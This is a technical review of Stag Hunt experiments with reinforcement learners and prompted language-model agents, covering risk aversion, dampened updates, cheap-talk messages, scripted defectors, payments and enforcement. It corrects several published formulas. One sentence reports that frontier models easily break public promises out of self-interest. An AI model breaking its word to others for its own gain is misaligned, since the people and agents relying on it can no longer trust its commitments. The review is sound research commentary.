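*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* applies risk aversion to a Stag Hunt with many moves. Its agents look for a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each player responds to the other's strategy by choosing better actions more often than worse ones (the quantal response), and judges actions by their risk-adjusted payoff (the risk sensitivity).

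Risk aversion is meant to make learning more stable. The algorithm estimates the payoffs at every step and solves the resulting small game. If that game has several Nash equilibria, a tiny error in the estimates can make the solution jump from one to another. A unique equilibrium that changes smoothly with the payoffs avoids this problem, but the equilibrium is unique only if the players are random or risk-averse enough. In a single round with payoffs of 4, 0, 2 and 2, a risk-neutral pair has a unique equilibrium only if the players' choices are so noisy that each hunts stag half the time.

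In the grid game, a meeting gives the two agents those same payoffs. The hares are close to the starting points and the stags are in the corners. After each meeting the agents start again with nothing, and an episode lasts 75 steps. The pair earns 8 points from a joint stag hunt and 4 from a meeting with two hares. The less risk-averse agents, which hunted stags, had a team return of about 60, which implies about 7.5 meetings per episode. The most risk-averse agents, which played hare, had a team return of about 20, which implies about 5. The hare players therefore earned less per meeting and also met less often, although their resource was nearer.

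At a set fraction of steps, the robustness test replaced the partner's action with a fixed one, such as a move in one direction. The hare players kept a larger share of their noiseless score than the stag hunters, but comparing shares favours agents that never cooperate. A stag hunter that keeps 40% of 60 points has 24, more than a hare player that keeps all of its 20. The stag hunter would fall behind that hare player only if it kept less than a third of its score. The appendix also plots unscaled rewards, which are a better guide for a designer.

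The noisy partner is also a poor substitute for a hare player. A partner that keeps walking in one direction may never reach a corner or a meeting, so the stag hunter loses time but doesn't necessarily meet a partner carrying a hare and earn 0. If the stag hunter always met such a partner, it would keep none of its score, while the hare player would keep all of its own. The noise test is therefore a poor measure of the lone-hunter loss. All the agents also came from a single training seed, which is a serious weakness in a game where chance early in training can determine whether agents learn to hunt stag or hare.

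A small value of the paper's risk parameter means an almost risk-neutral agent in the theory but a very risk-averse one in the experiments. The experimental labels are probably right, because agents with large values hunted stag, like the risk-neutral comparison agents, while those with small values took hare. Anyone who reuses the published settings should check which convention the code follows.

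Results from Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, are more encouraging for risk aversion. When the partner's action was replaced at 30% of steps, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their score, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%. Without these replacements, risk aversion hardly reduced scores. The cooks had no safe option equivalent to hunting hare. Some risk-averse cooks also earned two to three times as much reward as their partner, an unfamiliar agent trained with a Nash-based method. Both cooks received the same reward for each delivery, so this gap must come from the smaller rewards for steps such as filling the pot. It shows that the risk-averse cook did more of these steps, but not that the pair delivered more soup.

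### Dampening the reaction to a noisy partner

Ganguly and colleagues worry about the opposite failure, in which agents that have learned to cooperate give up too easily. A partner's exploration can set off the feedback that leads two learners to hare, especially near the threshold, where stag and hare earn about the same on average and the updates are mostly noise. They call the resulting collapse irreversible, which is true if both agents fall below the threshold and stop exploring. But a single learner will return to stag if its partner resumes hunting stag and the learner still tries stag occasionally.

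They argue that risk aversion makes this worse, using an objective that subtracts β standard deviations from the average payoff. In their game hare always pays the same, so only stag loses value. If q* is the ordinary threshold, the new one satisfies

q = q* + β√(q(1 − q)).

The paper's printed formula divides the last term by R − S, but this factor should cancel. With payoffs of 5, −5, 2 and 2 and β = 0.1, the corrected formula raises the threshold from 0.70 to about 0.74, while the printed one gives less than 0.71. Risk aversion therefore does shrink the stag basin, as the paper concludes, but by much more than it calculates.

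Their remedy is to apply caution to the learning updates instead of the payoffs. The agent keeps a running estimate q̂ of how often its partner hunts stag, and multiplies each update that follows stag by

1 / [1 + βq̂(1 − q̂)].

Updates after a choice of hare stay the same. The factor is 1 for a partner that always takes the same action and lowest for one that hunts stag half the time. With β at 1, it never falls below 0.8, although Ganguly and colleagues write that it approaches zero at maximum uncertainty.

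They predict that this lowers the threshold by βq*(1 − q*)/(R − S). Two of the three predictions in their table do not follow from the formula, and the May 2026 workshop version still contains the errors.

| Payoffs (joint hunt, hare, lone hunt) | Original threshold | Published prediction, β = 1 | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, −5 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 4, 2, −1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
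| 3, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In the first game, the range of beliefs that favour stag therefore grows from 0.30 to about 0.32, not to 0.42.

The formula also leaves out the learner's baseline, the recent average reward with which it compares each new one. The average update shows that dampening lowers the threshold by βq(1 − q)(b − P)/(R − S), where b is the baseline. The published formula is correct only when b is 1 point above the payoff for hare. After a long run of joint hunts in the first game, b is 5 and the threshold drops to 0.63. If the baseline keeps up with the agent's current average payoff, the threshold stays at 0.70 and dampening only slows learning. If b is below the payoff for hare, dampening raises the threshold.

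Dampening can therefore keep the agent cooperating for a while after a previously reliable partner becomes less reliable, but the agent may earn less as a result. Suppose the baseline b is 5 and the partner now hunts stag only 65% of the time. Stag earns 1.5 on average, which is 3.5 below the baseline, and dampening shrinks that shortfall to 2.85. Hare earns 2, which is 3 below the baseline. The agent therefore moves towards stag, although hare would earn it half a point more per round.

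A designer cannot rely on the published formula for the best β either. The formula is meant to balance a loss that falls as β rises against one that grows, but in the printed bound both losses grow with β. Among settings that dampen, the bound is therefore lowest for the one that dampens least.

### What the noisy partner shows

In Ganguly and colleagues' main experiment, the partner drew a new random strategy at every step. The draws favoured neither action, so the partner, which did not learn and was not hostile, hunted stag half the time on average. Over 3,000 episodes, the agent with β at 1 settled on stag, and it hunted stag more than 92% of the time in runs with extra noise in the partner's strategy. An agent with β at −1, which amplifies stag updates, ended up hunting stag about 10% of the time, and an ordinary learner 63–75%.

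Ganguly and colleagues do not state the payoffs for these runs, and whether hunting stag often is a success depends on them. If the runs used the payoffs in their table (5, 2 and −5), stag would earn 0 on average against this partner and hare would earn 2. The agent that hunted stag most often would then be the most exposed, and the agent that "collapsed" to hare would have made the best choice.

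The published results suggest a milder game. Ganguly and colleagues report two welfare ratios for each agent, and the product of these ratios should equal the best possible joint payoff divided by the joint payoff when the agent takes hare. The product is about 5.33 in every run. With a partner that hunts half the time, payoffs of 5, 2 and −5 would give 20, whereas payoffs of 4, 1 and 0 give 5.33 and also fit the hunting rates. In the milder game, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 1, so hunting was the better choice for the agent. But the threshold is only 0.25, far below the partner's hunting rate of 0.5, so the experiment does not test cooperation near the point where it is supposed to be fragile. The agent with β at −1 settled on hare even though the average update should still have moved it towards stag. Chance in its noisier updates may have trapped it early.

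The labels for β are also inconsistent. The main experiment calls β = 1 risk-seeking and β = −1 risk-averse. A further experiment reverses these labels, and its result is also the reverse of the main experiment's. When partner noise reached 40%, agents with β at 1 or 2 fell to about 50% cooperation, while those with β at −1 or 0 stayed above 90%. Ganguly and colleagues treat this as evidence against risk aversion over payoffs, so β probably refers to a different objective in that experiment. If it refers to the dampening factor, the two experiments contradict each other.

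It is also unclear whether the agents in the further experiment were right to keep hunting stag, because "40% noise" could mean two things. The payoffs are 5 for hunting stag together, −5 for hunting it alone and 2 for taking hare. If the partner takes hare 40% of the time, hunting stag earns 1 on average, which is less than the 2 from taking hare. If the partner acts at random 40% of the time and otherwise hunts stag, hunting stag earns 3 on average.

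### Protecting the payoff or preserving cooperation

The grid agents' risk aversion over payoffs guards against trusting a partner too much, while the learner's dampening guards against giving up on cooperation too soon. The table compares the two in the game with payoffs of 5, −5, 2 and 2. The risk-averse agent has a = 0.1 and knows how often its partner hunts. The dampened learner has β = 1 and has just finished a long run of joint hunts. Its column shows the action that its first updates favour.

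| Partner hunts stag | Average payoff from stag | Average payoff from hare | Risk-averse agent | Dampened learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 2 | Stag | Stag |
| 75% | 2.5 | 2 | Hare | Stag |
| 65% | 1.5 | 2 | Hare | Stag |
| 50% | 0 | 2 | Hare | Hare |
| 0% | −5 | 2 | Hare | Hare |

Each agent makes one mistake that loses it half a point per round. The risk-averse agent takes hare when its partner hunts stag 75% of the time, and the dampened learner keeps hunting stag when its partner does so only 65% of the time. With a = 1, the risk-averse agent would also take hare at 95% and lose 2.5 points per round. The dampened learner does better against a hare player than against an erratic partner, because its estimate q̂ soon approaches zero and the dampening disappears. It still loses 7 points in each round that it hunts alone before it adapts, and a frozen copy, which cannot adapt,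 would keep losing 7 points per round.

Optimistic learners are prone to the opposite mistake from risk-averse ones, which is to hunt stag with a partner that rarely joins. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that risk-seeking updates coordinated better than risk-neutral ones and simpler optimistic rules. But in the game with payoffs of 4, 0, 2 and 2, setting a to −1 lowers the threshold to 0.12, so the agent will hunt with a partner that joins only 15% of the time. It then earns 0.6 per round on average, when hare would earn 2.

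## Groups of hunters: messages, payments and enforcement

A hunter with one partner can protect itself by hunting hare once the partner does. When a stag hunt needs every member of a group, the same response limits the hunter's own loss but also ends the stag hunt for members who were willing to join.

A lone defector also does more damage in a group, because every hunter loses when the hunt fails. In El Mir and colleagues' four-player game, each player earns 10 points for a successful hunt, 3 for hare and 0 for a failed hunt. A defector gives up 7 points per round, while the three hunters together earn 9 fewer than they would from hare. Each hunter also misses the extra 7 points it would earn from a joint hunt, and cannot recover them while the defector stays in the group.

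Designers have used messages, payments between players and enforced rules to try to keep groups of hunters cooperating. How well these protect a hunter from a defector depends on whether the defector is trying to increase its own reward.

### Why a promise to hunt may prove nothing

The economist Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise to hunt stag can be worthless even though joint stag hunting is an equilibrium. In his example, R = 9, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 7. A player who plans to hunt stag wants its partner to join, because it then earns 9 instead of 0. A player who plans to take hare also wants its partner to hunt stag, because it then earns 8 instead of 7. Both would promise to hunt stag, so the partner cannot use the promise to tell them apart. The argument requires T > P, because if the two were equal, a player who plans to take hare would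 gain nothing by lying.

Other economists replied that a promise can still work if people expect others to believe it, since a player whose partner is about to hunt stag does best to hunt stag too. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this with students in Barcelona, using three Stag Hunts with T above P. One player in each pair sent a written message about their intended action. Pairs hunted stag together in 86% of rounds when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action, compared with 16% without messages.

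When senders had to choose their action first, the figure was 38%. Of the 95 senders who had already chosen hare, 63 still announced stag. As a result, only 57% of "stag" messages came from partners who were hunting stag, well below the threshold belief of 86% in that game. A frozen hare player resembles these senders because its policy fixes its action before it sends a message.

*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* reports an experiment in which both players sent messages. With payoffs of 1000, 0, 900 and 700, 81% of messages promised stag, but players hunted it only 42% of the time. In a second game, where hare always paid 800, they hunted stag 77% of the time. This difference supports Aumann, although the second game also has a slightly lower threshold (0.80 against 0.875). But when Charness repeated the first game with messages from only one player, 84% of pairs hunted stag together,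 so the way players exchange messages also matters.

Promises from language models deserve similar caution. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

### One liar among four language models

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), four language models played a Stag Hunt in which all four had to hunt the stag to catch it. Letting each model send one word before acting raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. El Mir and colleagues built on this work by replacing one of the four models, chosen at random, with a script that always sent the word "stag" and then took hare. The payoff for hare is 3 whatever the others do, so lying did not increase the script's own payoff.

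The main group consisted of Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Each game lasted five rounds, and the models could see all earlier messages, actions and payoffs. The table gives averages over 20 games per condition. The columns for rounds 1, 2 and 5 show how often the unscripted models chose stag.

| Defectors | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Whole group hunted stag | Payoff per round of the other models |
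|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 91% | 85% | 77% | 8.0 |
| One, always takes hare | 98% | 43% | 38% | 0% | 1.5 |
| Two, always take hare | 100% | 23% | 33% | 0% | 1.7 |
| One, takes hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 48% | 12% | 2.4 |

With a permanent defector in the group, no hunt could succeed, so the zeros follow from the rules and are less informative than how long the other agents kept hunting. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to hare for good after the first betrayal in all 32 of their games. They averaged 2.42 points per round, almost exactly what an agent gets by hunting once and then taking hare four times. Qwen and Llama switched for good in only 5 of 28 games and averaged 0.45, which means they hunted stag in about 85% of rounds. An agent that always took hare would have earned 3 points per round.

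The messages seem to have contributed to both the first loss and the later ones. Without messages, groups in the earlier work never hunted together, so a liar would probably have had fewer hunters to harm. In one game, Qwen noted in round 5 that one player had taken hare throughout, but it treated the repeated friendly messages as a sign of growing trust and hunted again. An agent that gave more weight to actions than to messages would have stopped hunting.

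The half-time defector calls for a different response, because if the other three had kept hunting, half of the hunts would have succeeded and each of them would have averaged 5 points, more than the 3 from hare. Their loss of confidence after the first betrayal therefore lowered their scores more than the defections alone would have. El Mir and colleagues say this defector captured the surplus from cooperation, because it earned 2.64 per round and the others 2.37. But it would have earned 3 by always taking hare, so it did not gain from its deception either.

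A model's response to betrayal can change with the group it plays in. When El Mir and colleagues put GPT-4o in two other groups of four, it ended up permanently on hare in all 27 games, including 12 in which it chose hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. In groups of five and six, it switched permanently in only 10 of 27 games. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also fell, from 17 of 17 games in a group of four to 8 of 14 in a group of six. The larger groups also contained different models, so either the group size or the mix of models could explain the change.

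### Limits on who sees which messages

El Mir and colleagues also restricted which messages each model saw in groups without a defector. In a ring, each model saw only its two neighbours' words. In a star, one model at the centre saw every word and the others saw only the centre's word. The table shows how often the whole group hunted stag.

| Messages visible to each model | Prompt described the limit | Prompt did not mention it |
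|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| Only the centre's (star) | 0% | 80% |

They conclude that cooperation collapses because the models worry about players they cannot see, not because they lack information. But the prompts also differ in other ways. Those that described the limit included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" The other prompts left out the number of players. Even when everyone saw every message, cooperation differed by 30 percentage points between the two prompts, so the wording has an effect of its own.

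Hiding the limit would be a risky way to promote cooperation. A model in the hidden ring also never sees the past actions of the player opposite it, so it could not identify that player as the cause of a failed hunt. None of the hidden-limit games included a defector.

In a star network with a defector, the other models hunted stag in 13% of rounds if the defector was at the centre and 28% if it was not, compared with 50% when everyone saw every message. Hunting less was the better response because no hunt could succeed in these games. It raised the models' average payoff from 1.5 to 2.6 with the defector at the centre and to 2.2 with the defector elsewhere. El Mir and colleagues nevertheless count the drop in hunting as further damage.

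El Mir and colleagues prompted these models to play and did not train them by reinforcement learning in this game. The results show how general-purpose models respond to a page of rules and a few rounds of history, not what an agent would do after thousands of games with stag-hunting copies of itself. Qwen and Llama behaved much like unguarded stag hunters, but they cannot have learned this persistence through self-play in this game, and a different prompt might remove it. All four models in the main group date from 2024. Piche and colleagues did train language models to respond to defectors, but not in a Stag Hunt.

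### Groups that can spare a member

A hunt that needs only some of the players can succeed even if one defects. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied such games in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, using seven language models that were again prompted, not trained. In their main setting, five copies of one model play for up to four rounds, and the hunt succeeds if at least three choose stag. A player who chooses stag earns 4 if the hunt succeeds and 0 if it fails, while a player who chooses hare always earns 2.

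The five models act one after another, and each sees the reports of those before it. A simulator corrupts one to four of them by reversing their choices. If a corrupted model chooses stag, the simulator records hare as its action, reports hare to the others and generates a matching justification. The others do not know that this can happen.

With one corrupted agent forced to hunt hare, 97% of hunts still succeeded because the group had two members to spare. With four corrupted agents, only 12% succeeded, although 78% would have succeeded if the simulator had carried out the models' original choices. Most of the fall therefore came from the simulator's reversals, since reversing three or more of five stag choices leaves at most two hunters, too few to succeed.

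The uncorrupted models chose stag less often as corruption increased, but they still averaged only 1.70 points with three corrupted agents and 1.44 with four, less than the 2 they would have earned by always choosing hare. The prompt may partly explain why they didn't choose hare more often, because it told them to help the group reach the best equilibrium, whereas El Mir and colleagues told their models to maximise their own score.

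Despite the title, the models in this game could trust the reports, because the simulator changed a corrupted agent's report and action together. An uncorrupted model that acted last could count the earlier reports and know whether choosing stag would succeed. The experiment therefore tests how models react to unexpected defections, not to lies. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of misleading messages from those of changed actions. They also ran no matching games without corruption, so they cannot say how much the first corrupted agent reduced cooperation.

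### Watching others without talking

Ilami and Heydari allowed no messages in their ten-player hunt, which succeeded only if everyone took part. The players were copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, and played 20 rounds. After each round, every agent learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many players had taken hare. Ilami and Heydari then added as many as 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. They ran 12 games per condition.

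In the Stag Hunt, neither the number of links nor their pattern significantly affected the group's total score. That score, which counted later rounds slightly less, averaged 2,082 without links and 2,408 when everyone could see everyone else. A group that always hunted stag would score 2,566, and one that always took hare would score about 1,540.

The agents copied the agents they could see, more strongly than in any of the other five games. An agent's probability of hunting stag rose by 66 percentage points more when all the agents it observed had hunted stag in the previous round than when they had all taken hare. Such copying could spread hare through a group after one visible defection, but Ilami and Heydari did not include a planned defector. Even without one, agents that received a small number of links, mainly in the later rounds, scored an average of 1,247, less than they would have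 earned by always taking hare. With only 12 games, the difference between these agents and those that received a steady supply of links could be due to chance.

### Agents that pay each other

Payments change the rewards, so they could in principle offset a lone stag hunter's loss. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) let each reinforcement learner choose between stag and hare and also decide whether to give its partner a fixed amount of its reward. They used Stag Hunts with R = 2, T = P = 1, and S at −2, −6 or −10. A gift reduces the partner's risk while both are still learning, and the option to give made selfish learners more likely to end up hunting stag together.

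Wang and colleagues prove that in a one-round game an agent always does better by keeping its reward, whatever the other does, so the gifts stop once both agents have settled on an equilibrium. They present this as an advantage because the original game is unchanged, but it also leaves a trained hunter with no protection against a hare player that gives nothing. With such a partner, the hunter still loses 3, 7 or 11 points per round compared with taking hare. Their experiments measure how often pairs of learners reach stag, not how a trained hunter fares with this kind of partner.

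A payment made before the round could also work as a more credible promise. Suppose the learner hunts stag only if its partner pays first. Compared with both taking hare, a self-interested partner gains T − P if it takes hare while the learner hunts, and R − P, which is larger, if it hunts too. A partner that plans to take hare will not pay more than T − P, so a payment between T − P and R − P is evidence that a self-interested partner means to hunt.

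With Roman and colleagues' payoffs, this payment lies between 0.5 and 0.75, more than the lone-hunter loss of 0.25. With Aumann's payoffs, it lies between 1 and 2, but the lone-hunter loss is 7. A malicious partner could pay 1.5 points and still leave the learner 5.5 points worse off than if it had taken hare. None of these experiments tests such a payment.

### How payments can be exploited

*Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) shows that an agent can train its partner by sending it rewards and then stop sending them. The agents use Learning to Incentivize Others, in which each agent learns what rewards to send by estimating how those rewards will change the other agent's policy. The rewards an agent sends are subtracted from its own score.

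The main test is a two-player version of Escape Room. One player must pull a lever, losing 1 point, before the other can leave through a door and gain 1.1. Independent learners both stay where they are and score 0. With payments, one agent learned to take the door. The other kept pulling the lever after the payments stopped and finished below 0. Chelărescu measures exploitation as how far an agent's score falls below what it would have earned as an independent learner.

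Chelărescu then gave the agents an action that rejects incoming rewards. This stopped both the exploitation and the cooperation, and both agents went back to scoring 0. In Cleanup, a larger game in which one player cleans a river so that another can collect apples, the apple collector gave away so much in rewards that it scored −60 while the cleaner scored 100. Independent learners scored 5 each.

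Neither game is a Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, a partner that stopped paying a stag hunter would still do best to hunt stag, so exploitation for profit is less likely. But an adversary could exploit the same weakness by paying the learner until it reliably hunts stag, then switching to hare. Chelărescu tested only pairs in which both agents respond to rewards.

### Votes, fines and compensation

Enforcement gives a third party power over the players. Long took the idea from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people escape a state of war only by submitting to a sovereign. Four learning agents share a 4 × 4 grid, where they can farm their own land or invade someone else's. An invader gains 10 points and its victim loses 25. Long's enforcement scheme combines three changes:

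- Whenever one agent learns from an action, the others update their own estimates as if they had taken it.
- The agents vote regularly on whether to defer to the sovereign. If more than half agree, everyone must stay on their own land and farm until the next vote.
- After a successful vote, every agent receives a bonus. After a failed one, those who voted to defer lose 10 points.

Agents trained with all three changes almost stopped invading each other, while ordinary learners kept doing so. Long did not test the changes separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

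Long also paired the trained agents with ordinary learners, and in about two thirds of 15 runs the resulting payoffs formed a Stag Hunt. In the run reported in detail, a cooperative agent averaged 0.459 points with another cooperative agent and 0.426 with an ordinary learner, while two ordinary learners averaged 0.455 each. The vote did not remove the cooperative agent's small loss of 0.029 (0.455 minus 0.426). A two-player vote passes only if both players agree, so it cannot bind a lone defector.

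In the four-player game, three votes would stop a fourth player that invades regardless of its rewards, because the rule prevents it from acting. The bonus would not change that player's behavior, and a failed vote would penalize the players who tried to cooperate. Long did not test a player that always invades or one that the vote could not bind.

Fining a defector and compensating its victim differ in a similar way. In the matrix with R = 4, S = −10, T = 3 and P = 1, the threshold belief is 0.92. Suppose an enforcer fines a player 10 points for taking hare while its partner hunts stag. If the enforcer keeps the money, the threshold falls to 0.50, so a learner will hunt with less reliable partners but still gets −10 whenever a partner takes hare despite the fine. If the enforcer gives the money to the lone hunter instead, the threshold falls to 0.08 and the hunter gets 0. A transfer of 11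 would give the hunter 1, the same as if it had also taken hare, whatever the partner's motives.

The enforcer must be able to collect this money from an unwilling partner, for example by taking a deposit before the hunt. In a group, the deposit has to cover every hunter that one defector could harm, which comes to 9 points in El Mir and colleagues' game and 108 in Ilami and Heydari's, where a member earns only 20 from a successful hunt.
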